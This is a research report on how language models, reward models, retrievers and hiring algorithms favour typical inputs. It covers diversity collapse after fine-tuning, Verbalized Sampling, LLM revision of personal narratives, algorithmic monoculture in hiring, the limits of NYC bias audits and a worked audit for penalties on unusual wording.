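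The paper proves that SFT on a limited number of examples does not inherently make a model under-dispersed or over-dispersed. Random variation between training runs and larger systematic error both raise the average ratio, but the ratio also depends on where the systematic error lies. If the model gives too little probability to the target's most common answers, this can outweigh the other two effects and leave the model over-dispersed.

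Before further training, three of four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families gave survey answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. When the models wrote programs, both Gemma models were too uniform compared with human programmers, while both Qwen models were too varied. Further training on human examples moved the ratios toward 1, the human level, from both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey responses, every model's median was within 10% of that level.

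Fine-tuning on small amounts of data sometimes moved a model further from the human level. One Qwen model started close to that level on the surveys, but early in fine-tuning its ratio on one of them rose to 2.22 before it recovered. The direct evidence that training itself can leave a model over-dispersed is more limited, since it comes from small models trained from scratch on an artificial language, and only with the smallest samples.

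These results help explain why SFT narrowed Olmo 3 so much. A model that accurately imitates its examples will end up about as varied as they are. If two language models wrote the examples, even perfect imitation will reproduce those models' habits.

### Why raising the temperature isn't enough

Raising the temperature often fails to fix repetitive output, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied why. At a typical step, a tuned model gives most of its probability to a few suitable tokens. The other suitable tokens are ranked far lower, among thousands that would ruin the text. A higher temperature makes all of these lower-ranked tokens more likely. Each bad token remains unlikely, but there are so many that their total probability grows quickly.

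The losses compound over a long answer. The researchers prove this for a simplified model where probability falls by a constant factor from each token to the next. At any temperature that keeps nearly all answers valid, each point where the text could go more than one way at least halves the share of valid answers that the generator effectively covers. After ten such points, it covers at most about 0.1% of them. Real text doesn't satisfy all the assumptions, so this figure is only an illustration.

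Cutting off the lowest-ranked tokens doesn't solve the problem either, because some suitable tokens rank below unsuitable ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and sizes, but did not establish which stage of training causes it.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the request instead. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives its most likely joke, but the most likely response to a request for a distribution of jokes should contain a range of them.

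The test used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with several models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives average diversity scores on the same 0-to-100 scale as before.

| Task | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

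Verbalized Sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. But asking for a list without probabilities achieved about 60% of that gain for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. The last two columns give the fairer comparison, in which stating probabilities increases diversity by only 6% to 20%.

People's ratings show a slightly different pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories averaged 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, the averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01. Asking the model to state probabilities may therefore matter for stories, while for jokes nearly all the benefit comes from asking for several at once.

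A model writing a list can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which probably explains much of the gain. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested lists on a larger scale, with 18 open models and 50 answers per question. They asked for one answer, two answers, or all the answers the model could generate. With a randomly chosen model, the 50 answers included about 14 distinct ones when the prompt asked for one at a time, and about 28 when it asked for all of them.

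However, average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers later in a list tended to be worse. The answers also became much shorter. Asking for everything still scored higher on Liu and colleagues' combined measure, which adds up the quality of the distinct answers. A reward model scored the answers, so some of the decline could be a penalty for unusual answers rather than a real loss of quality.

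Verbalized Sampling shows that tuning hasn't erased the alternatives. After DPO, the Tulu model scored about 30 for diversity with this method, compared with 10.8 for single requests and 45.4 for the base model. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Sampling from those probabilities would undo the sharpening, but Wyoming would still come up much less often than California, so giving every good answer an equal chance takes more than a return to the base model's frequencies.

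Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below some threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that lower thresholds gave Gemini 2.5 Flash more diverse output, whereas a similar instruction had no measurable effect on how predictable Zephyr's stories were. Gemini is a much stronger model, and larger models generally benefited more from Verbalized Sampling. The tests also measured different things, since a set of stories can vary widely even if each one is predictable.

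The method has no memory from one request to the next. Mozo Quesada and colleagues dealt with this in their work on character names, for which 20 models wrote 44,782 stories in four languages. They had a model write a story with placeholders for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. This alone cut the chance of two characters sharing a name by an average of 89%. When they added a running count of names already used, the chance fell by 95%, from 7.3% to 0.4%.

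Banning the most overused names worked badly. The models overused other names instead, and the share of generated names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. A ban penalizes particular names but doesn't change whatever makes the model repeat itself.

### Revising personal stories

A model's preferences affect the human writing it edits. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three leading models revise 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken stories. Each model revised every narrative under three instructions: to improve it, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

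All three models made the stories more predictable to GPT-2, the reference model. The table gives the fall in perplexity as Cohen's d, next to the average size of the change in 13 style features when the models were asked to improve the text. The last column shows how often a program could match a revised story to its original, among all 300, by style. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

| Model | Fall in perplexity (d) | Change in style (d) | Matched to original |
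|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 1.29 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 1.45 | 1.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed the measured style features the least but lowered perplexity the most, and Gemini did the reverse. An audit based on perplexity alone would miss most of Gemini's changes to these stories. Gemini may have lowered perplexity the least because it increased vocabulary variety the most, which could offset the effect of smoother sentences. GPT-2, the reference model for perplexity, is very old, and a newer one might rank the three generators differently.

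The style changes went in the same direction for all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 53%. The share of texts containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. The models also used fewer words such as "because" and more phrases such as "looking back", which makes the narrators seem more distant from what happened to them. Transcripts of speech lost far more contractions than written recollections did, as we would expect if the models were making every text more like edited prose.

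Some of this is ordinary editing. In a story about breaking up with a boyfriend, GPT-5.4 splits up the narrator's long, loosely connected sentences and changes "reoccurring" to "recurring". Both changes probably lower perplexity, and someone who asks for an improvement may want them. But GPT-5.4 also changes "We'd been friends" to "We had been friends", although the contraction wasn't an error. Van Nuenen did not ask readers whether the revised stories were better. He also did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so the study doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

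Telling the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by only about a third, from a d of 1.11 to 0.76. This is the clearest evidence that they replace unusual wording against the writer's wishes. The models mostly kept contractions, but the instruction did little to stop them from removing first-person pronouns and common function words.

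## Whether the cases share a mechanism

A model that makes a storyteller's phrasing more conventional and a hiring algorithm that rarely selects theater graduates both disadvantage atypical inputs, but not necessarily for the same reason. Researchers have offered five main explanations, and several can apply to the same system.

### Four ways to penalize a good item

Scores may reflect a base model's probabilities, because later training uses far less data and may only adjust them. The best evidence is that reward models trained on identical comparisons can rank words differently if their base models differ. The differences extend to the highest-scoring words, which matter most because a generator trained on the scores will move toward them. Christian and colleagues examined the ten highest-scoring words for questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In reward models built on Llama,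 an average of 2.3 of the ten words expressed agency, compared with none in those built on Gemma. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" in the underlying language models generally widened with model size, so using larger models may not solve the problem.

Alternatively, human raters may prefer the familiar. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that people like things more when they have seen them before (mere exposure) or can process them easily (fluency), and that people examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. If this preference affects the ratings, a more accurate reward model won't help, because it will reproduce the preference more accurately. The effect should be greatest where many answers are about equally useful, as with jokes, because raters then choose the more typical ones.

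Training on labels can also give a model a shortcut that coincides with typicality, even if nobody prefers typical items. Retrievers seem to have learned to favor polished prose because the passages marked as relevant were more polished than the rest. Other shortcuts have little to do with typicality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method meant to stop reward models from exploiting features such as an answer's length and number of paragraphs.

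Even when raters are unbiased and labels aren't misleading, a sound estimation method can penalize strong candidates if there is little reliable evidence about them, because it shrinks their estimated scores toward the average.

### The argument that typical items are better

The fifth explanation is that typical items deserve their higher scores. There are usually more ways to get something wrong than right. A word has one or two accepted spellings and many misspellings, nearly all of them rarer. Conventions also tend to last when they are useful. A recruiter with 200 resumes can find a candidate's last job faster if it is where most people put it.

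Research on generated text partly supports this argument. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a study in which raising the temperature was weakly related to how novel people found the text and more strongly related to incoherence. But the most predictable text isn't the best, as the ratings of GPT-2's output showed. The argument is also weaker for human writing, because a person who writes "shepherded" probably chose the word for a reason, whereas a generator at a high temperature picks improbable words at random.

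If unusual items are worse on average, a scorer that measures quality perfectly will give them lower average scores without penalizing any of them. A scorer with imperfect information may penalize good unusual items, because it shrinks its estimates toward the average for unusual items rather than the average for all items.

Suppose typical items average 50 and unusual ones 45, and one item of each kind has a true quality of 80 and a signal of 80. With a reliability of 0.8, the typical item gets an estimate of 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 and the unusual one gets 45 + 0.8 × 35 = 73. With a reliability of 0.4, the estimates are 62 and 59. The penalty is the difference between the group averages multiplied by (1 − reliability), so it shrinks when the scorer has more reliable information about each item. This may be one reason the style of a cover letter affected judges' scores much less when they also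 had the candidate's CV.

Ordinary shrinkage toward a common average raises the estimates of weak unusual items. Shrinkage toward a lower group average gives unusual items lower estimates than ordinary shrinkage does, and in this example the difference is the same for weak and strong items.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations by what they predict in three tests. "Labeled training" means training on ratings, relevance labels or past outcomes.

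| Explanation | Before labeled training | In pairs of equal quality | With more data on unusual items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited probabilities | The penalty already exists | The penalty remains | It shrinks if the data goes into the base model's training text |
| Raters' taste | No penalty | The penalty remains | More ratings reproduce it |
| Shortcuts in labels | No penalty | The penalty remains, and its direction depends on the labels | It shrinks if the labels no longer favor one style |
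| Shrinkage | No penalty | Strong unusual items lose and weak ones gain | It shrinks, unless the signal itself stays unreliable |
| Typical items are better | Lower scores if the model can already judge quality | No penalty if the scorer sees quality clearly | A real difference in quality remains |

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran the first of these tests on hiring decisions. They gave ten open language models from ten developers a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, and asked each model to choose one candidate to interview. They tested each model in a base version and a version tuned after its original training. The profiles came from statistical patterns in millions of real vacancies and careers, across 76 occupations. In one profile of each pair, they varied the name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age.

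Tuning made the models' choices depend more on qualifications. Measures of how well a candidate's job titles, skills and degree matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the tuned models'. Tuning also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. In Olmo, the one family whose intermediate stages the researchers tested, SFT increased the age bias and was also the stage that most improved selection by qualifications.

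The added age bias came from later training, so it is hard to attribute to base-model probabilities. But being over 45 isn't rare, so the bias is only indirect evidence about atypicality. The result on qualifications is also ambiguous, because Bone and colleagues measured a match by similarity in meaning, for example between the candidate's job title and the vacancy's. An unusual title for the same work could count as a poor match, so some of what looks like better judgment may be a penalty for unfamiliar terms.

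### The six cases compared

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Main reason | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume wording | Unclear; inherited probabilities or shortcuts could both explain it | Models chose machine-written summaries even when people thought the human ones were better | Whether the preference existed before tuning |
| Rare backgrounds in hiring | Shrinkage | There are few past records of similar people, and the data excludes wording | How much biased hiring decisions also lower the estimates |
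| Search | Shortcuts in labels | The preference changes with the passages used in training | Why balanced training removes only about half of it |
| Reward models | A mixture of inherited probabilities, raters' taste and shortcuts | Base models affect scores, raters favor typical answers of equal correctness, and jargon scores too highly | Why human-written dialect gets no consistent penalty |
| Judges | Inherited probabilities, in part | Differences in perplexity account for much of the preference for a judge's own model family | Why tuning hardly changes the preference for predictable stories |
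| Generators | Narrow training examples, plus a reward that sharpens the output | Much of the narrowing happens in SFT, before any preference comparisons | Why some favorites, such as the name Elara, are rare in human writing |

Real differences in quality may contribute to all six cases, but they can't easily explain the results for resumes and search. In the search experiments, people judged nearly all the human and machine versions equally relevant.

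Retrievers provide the clearest evidence against the idea that the penalty is inherited from the base model's probabilities. If text gets lower scores because the base model finds it improbable, the penalty should exist before anyone adds relevance labels. But in experiments by Huang and colleagues, SimCSE, a retriever trained without such labels, favored human text on 13 of 14 data sets. After training on MS MARCO, it favored machine-written text on 13 of them and favored neither on the other. Both versions share a base model, so the labels must have reversed the preference. Annotators' general taste for familiar text is also unlikely to be the cause, because their task was to mark passages that answered a question, not to compare two styles.

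Results from judges are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. A tuned model uses the same weights to write and to judge, so if its verdicts followed its probabilities, both should change together. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that OLMo-2's final model predicted the base model's stories worse than the base model did, by 0.43 nats per token, and predicted its own stories better than the base model did, by 0.58 nats per token. Tuning tended to make the same OLMo-2 stories more predictable to Zephyr's model as to OLMo-2's (a correlation of 0.68). Tuning had therefore made tuned writing much more predictable to the judges, even when it came from another model family, yet their estimated preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point.

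This is also some evidence against the idea that preference tuning passes raters' taste on to everything a model does, though the study could have missed a small change.

No single explanation fits all six cases. Inherited probabilities can't explain why labels reverse a retriever's preference, and shortcuts in labels can't explain why two reward models trained on the same labels disagree. Shrinkage explains why strong candidates with rare backgrounds miss a shortlist, but not why a judge chooses its own wording in nine out of ten pairs.

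### A small gap at a high cutoff

Penalties with different causes can have similar consequences when only the top of a ranking counts. Suppose unpenalized scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the top 5% of typical candidates get interviews. The cutoff is then 1.645. If unusual candidates are equally good but lose 0.2 points, they need an unpenalized score of 1.845, which only 3.3% of them have. The penalty therefore cuts their chance of an interview by about a third.

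The same penalty matters more with a high cutoff than with a low one. The table is based on the assumption that there are too few unusual candidates to move the cutoff.

| Typical candidates selected | Unusual candidates selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50 |

This arithmetic applies to any kind of bias. Hardy, Tey and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in context*, estimated the practical effects of bias against subgroups across many hiring scenarios and concluded that small biases have big consequences.

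A cutoff magnifies real differences in the same way, so a shortage of unusual candidates on a shortlist isn't evidence of a penalty. If unusual candidates really were 0.2 standard deviations worse on average, the table would be identical. Spread matters too. If unusual candidates scored 0.2 lower on average but had a standard deviation of 1.2, 6.2% of them would pass the cutoff, compared with 5% of typical candidates.

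### Optimization against a reward

Training a generator to raise a reward can magnify a small gap much more than a cutoff does, because the odds between two answers depend exponentially on the difference in their rewards divided by the KL weight β. If two answers are equally good and equally probable in the base model, but one has a reward 0.2 lower, the tuned model will produce it less often by a factor of

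ratio = e^(−0.2/β)

The ratio is 0.65 with β = 0.46, the same as for the 5% cutoff, and 0.14 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, the less favored answer appears about once for every 500 million times the other does. A shortlist also treats everyone above the cutoff alike, whereas a generator favors the highest-scoring answer over others that are nearly as good.

Training can make a common answer more common even without a penalty in the reward. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, when training only maximizes the average reward, the odds between two answers change at the rate

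d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. Correct answers earn 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing, so the average is 0.9 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. The common answer's term is 0.06 and the rarer one's is 0.03, so the common answer pulls ahead although the rewards are equal. The paper describes this growth as exponential, but in this example it slows down as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero.

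If training reached the optimum, a KL penalty would keep the odds between two equally rewarded answers the same as in the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network may be unable to represent that optimum, and that a small penalty weight β then makes it collapse onto a few safe answers. For example, a varied generator might give valid answers 97% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base model, while a narrow one might give valid answers 99.9% of the time with a divergence of 5. The narrow generator's reward is 0.029 higher and its penalty is 4.5β larger, so training favors it whenever β is below about 0.006. The discarded answers may have nothing wrong with them, because the network makes fewer mistakes when it has fewer answers to get right.

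### When employers share a model

A penalty also matters more if applicants encounter it everywhere. With the 5% cutoff and 20 employers who judge independently, a typical candidate has a 64% chance of at least one interview, and an unusual one who loses 0.2 points at every employer has a 48% chance. If all 20 employers use the same scores and the same cutoff, the chances fall to 5% and 3.3%, however many applications the candidates send.

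In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems that only share components, such as training data, will also tend to reject the same people.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a real system. It covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gives higher scores to applicants who resemble those employees, so someone who would do the job well in a different way could get a low score.

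On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applicants. If rejections were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, and 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Bommasani and colleagues also ran a simulation in which people applied more widely than they actually had. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. None of the 939 simulated applicants would have been rejected by every model.

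These comparisons treat applicants as interchangeable. If some people are better suited to most jobs, even independent employers will often agree about them, so some of the excess may be legitimate. To support their baseline, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent fictitious resumes to 108 large US companies, where rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But that experiment used resumes designed to be about equally appealing, which removed the main reason for independent employers to agree. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that shared algorithms caused all of the difference.

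Using different models does less than one might expect to keep firms from rejecting the same applicants. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate 60 resumes for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 firms with the same job description, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably poor fits for the job, but the models also shared mistakes, and more accurate models had more similar errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

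Tuning seems to increase this agreement. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the tuned ones. It would be about 1% if the models chose at random and about 50% if they always agreed, since each comparison has one loser. Most of the increase came from agreement on factors other than race, gender and age, and the researchers attribute this agreement to qualifications. Because of the age bias, 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

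Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm can hire the runner-up, so as many people end up without work as when each firm has its own algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out under either system.

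This is a good objection to counting rejections as lost jobs. It is less reassuring about unusual candidates, because a consistent penalty makes the rankings nonrandom. Unusual candidates will be overrepresented among the people left without jobs, whether one algorithm penalizes them or twenty do. Giving employers different algorithms helps only if the algorithms have different biases. That could help with a preference inherited from one base model, since Llama and Gemma favor different words, but it would do little about a shortcut that every vendor's model learned from the same labels.

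Sending more applications also helps applicants less when employers share a model. In a simulated market by Kim and colleagues, where each firm had one job to fill, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if firms ranked candidates at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same language model. The shared model also had benefits. People who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, and those who could send more applications had a smaller advantage.

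Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. A single algorithm loses the benefit of combining several independent judgments, and it tends to choose familiar kinds of candidates over unfamiliar ones. When employers use different algorithms, one employer may overrate an unfamiliar candidate, hire that person and learn from the result. With a shared algorithm, every employer underestimates the same candidates, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the error. One algorithm that combined many different ones could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it would be practical to build.

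## How fairness to atypical inputs could be measured

Audits of hiring algorithms usually compare groups. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023 according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The state comptroller has called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Even if the law were perfectly enforced, its audits would miss many penalties for atypical applicants.

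### What a bias audit compares

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each category of applicant:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median applicant. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Before the law took effect, Fortune (2021) reported criticism that the law left out disability and age.

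Under US employment guidelines, a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The city's rule has no such threshold. According to the city's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require employers to act on the results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Suppose 5% of the applicants in every category have unusual backgrounds, and a tool selects 50% of typical applicants but only 20% of equally good unusual ones. Each category's selection rate is then 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 20% = 48.5%, so every impact ratio is 1. The audit detects no disparity, even though unusual applicants are less than half as likely to be selected as typical ones.

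Adding categories soon stops helping because too few people fall into each one. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations. The rule's example of a resume audit has only 2,571 applicants with a known sex and race, which would be about 2.5 per combination. Auditors may also omit the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data. In the example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio, though the employer would still have to publish their number and selection rate. The ratio is also very imprecise, since selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90.

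Measuring a penalty at the median can understate its effect if employers interview only the top applicants. Even if unusual candidates were treated as a separate category, a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations would pass the 0.8 threshold at the median but fail it with a top-5% cutoff.

Pooling data from several employers, which the rule allows, can hide differences even between the groups the rule covers. In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. They recommend auditing by position, which would fix this problem but wouldn't detect a penalty that is equally common in every group.

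### Measures that don't need groups

The most direct measure is the slope of score on typicality at fixed quality:

score = a + b × typicality + c × quality + error

If b is positive, the more typical of two equally good items gets the higher score on average. Measures of source bias in search similarly compare human and machine versions of a passage.

The slope is an average, so it can miss a penalty that affects only the most extreme items. Opposite effects can also cancel, for example if a reward model overrates jargon and underrates misspelled answers, or if shrinkage raises some scores and lowers others. To detect shrinkage, an auditor can add the term d × typicality × quality. A positive d means scores follow quality more closely for typical items.

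Another approach is to compare error and calibration at different levels of atypicality. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% are correct. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input x to a classifier as

atypicality = −max over classes y of ln P(x | y)

An input is therefore atypical if it would be an improbable example of every class. The researchers sorted inputs into equally large levels of atypicality, then grouped the predictions at each level into bins of similar confidence:

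calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested image classifiers, a text classifier and Alpaca 7B, an early language model that classified texts such as film reviews and news articles. Accuracy fell and calibration error rose as inputs became more atypical. In the image tests with rare classes, they grouped inputs by the rarity of the class instead and found the same pattern. Among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were more overconfident. They also proved, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that overconfidence grows with an input's distance from the average, and that the difference in overconfidence between typical and atypical inputs is larger with less training data.

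All these models are old as of late 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. The Alpaca measurement used a prompt's total surprise instead of the average per token, which makes long prompts look more atypical.

An overconfident prediction that someone will do well helps that person, so overconfidence isn't always a penalty. A well-calibrated model can still penalize unusual people. Suppose 30 of 100 typical applicants and 30 of 100 unusual applicants would do a job well. A model gives every unusual applicant a 30% chance of doing well. It gives 30 of the typical applicants a 90% chance, and 27 of them would do well. It gives the other 70 about a 4% chance, and 3 of them would do well. The model is calibrated for both groups, but an employer who interviews everyone above 50% will interview no unusual applicants. Error rates show the difference, because the cutoff sorts 94%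 of the typical applicants correctly but only 70% of the unusual ones.

An auditor can also look directly at the people a system serves worst. If n people each have a loss, such as the number of points by which their score falls short of their quality, then

tail loss = sum of the αn largest losses / αn

where α is the fraction of interest. If nine people lose 1 point and one person loses 11, the average loss is 2, but the tail loss for the worst-served 10% is 11. Nobody has to decide beforehand which group that person belongs to. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, a Canadian group that works on accessibility, recommends a related measure, which is to report worst-case accuracy for subgroups alongside average accuracy.

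The worst-served people may not be atypical, though, and some are in that group by chance. If losses are purely random and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the worst-served 10% will still have an average loss of 8.8 points. An auditor should therefore use one set of quality ratings to identify the worst-served people and another to measure their losses.

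Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express this as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and d measures how different two people are for the task. Suppose two applicants have the same qualifications but describe them differently. If d depends only on qualifications, it is zero and they must have the same chance of an interview. If d also counts differences in wording and equals 0.3, the system can give one a 60% chance and the other 30%. The choice of d determines whether the test can find a penalty for wording. A system that rejects everyone passes the test. The number of violations, like a flip rate, doesn't show whether the unusual applicant usually loses.

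The table compares how the measures respond to three hypothetical faults. It assumes that unusual candidates are equally common in every group and that d does not depend on wording.

| Fault | Impact ratio | Slope | Calibration by atypicality | Tail loss | Individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual candidates lose 5 points | No change | Positive | Worse for unusual candidates | Rises | Violated |
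| Unusual candidates all get middling scores | No change, if gains and losses cancel | Zero without the extra term | Can be perfect | Rises | Violated |
| Everyone's score varies at random | No change | Zero | Equally bad for everyone | Rises | Violated if applicants' scores vary independently |

Only the slope tests directly for an average penalty, but, as the second row shows, it should accompany a measure of error.

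### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants to know whether its screener, which scores resumes from 0 to 100, penalizes unusual wording. The numbers here are invented.

The auditor chooses a reference model before seeing any scores. A base model unrelated to the screener is a sensible choice, because using the screener's own base model would instead test whether the screener favors text that its own base model predicts well. The auditor places the job advertisement before each resume and measures the resume's average log-probability per token. The auditor later repeats the analysis with a second reference model.

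To measure quality independently, an assistant turns each resume into a fact sheet with standard names for skills and duties. Two hiring managers rate every sheet from 0 to 100 without seeing the original resume or the screener's score, so they can't favor familiar prose. They may still favor familiar careers, so this design tests penalties on wording better than penalties on backgrounds. Past hiring decisions would be a worse measure of quality because the screener may have influenced them.

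The auditor then applies a quality floor, keeping only resumes that meet every requirement of the job and have an average rating of at least 60. Without this floor, the points that weak candidates gain from shrinkage could hide the points that strong ones lose.

The auditor then pairs resumes for the same job that are similar in length and rated within 2 points of each other, but differ in typicality by at least 0.4 nats per token. Each resume appears in only one pair. Using real resumes avoids having to get a model to write text that is both good and unpredictable, which is difficult. In the table, each difference is the typical resume's value minus the unusual one's.

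| Pair | Difference in typicality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 4 |

The average difference in score is 3.25 points. To estimate the slope, the auditor fits a line through zero, since two equally good and equally typical resumes should get the same score on average:

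b = Σ (difference in typicality × difference in score) / Σ (difference in typicality)² = 21.2 / 4.74 = 4.5

An unusual resume therefore loses about 4.5 points for each nat of extra surprise per token. The squared distances of the scores from this line sum to 49.2. With eight pairs and one estimated slope, the slope's standard error is √(49.2 / 7 / 4.74) = 1.22, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 7.4 points.

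These figures are easier for an employer to understand as chances of an interview. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 and the top 5% of typical candidates get interviews, an equally good candidate whose resume is one nat more surprising has a 2.6% chance of getting one. The confidence interval corresponds to chances between 1.6% and 4.0%.

Eight pairs are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real audit would need hundreds to cover different jobs and kinds of unusual wording. With 200 pairs that varied as much as these, the interval would narrow to roughly 4.0 to 5.0 points. The interval would still reflect only sampling error, so the auditor should also report the slope from the second reference model. If the two slopes disagree, the penalty may apply to something that is unusual according to only one of the models.

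### When the quality ratings are wrong

Random error in the ratings can make an accurate screener appear to penalize unusual resumes. Suppose typical resumes have an average quality of 70 and unusual ones 60, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5. If a resume of each kind is rated 70, the best estimate of quality is 70 for the typical one but 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 65 for the unusual one. A screener that measured quality perfectly would score the unusual resume 5 points lower on average, and an audit comparing resumes with equal ratings would wrongly report a penalty. As with shrinkage toward a group average, the false gap is the difference in average quality multiplied by (1 − reliability).

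The auditor can use agreement between raters to help estimate reliability. If the two managers' ratings have a correlation of 0.67 and their errors are independent, the average of the two ratings has a reliability of 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80. If unusual resumes in the worked audit were also 4 points worse on average, random error would account for 0.8 points of the 3.25-point gap.

A bias that the raters share with the screener can hide a penalty. If both take 5 points off unusual resumes, pairs with equal ratings will get equal scores and the slope will be zero. Hiring more raters with the same bias won't help, and their close agreement could make the ratings look more trustworthy than they are. The fact sheets should keep bias about wording out of the ratings. If raters have to see the original text, the auditor can give some of them the same facts in different words and measure how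 much their ratings change.

### The case for putting outliers first

A person with a unique combination of traits will never appear in enough matched pairs to produce a statistically significant result. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre, argues that systems should prioritize such people.

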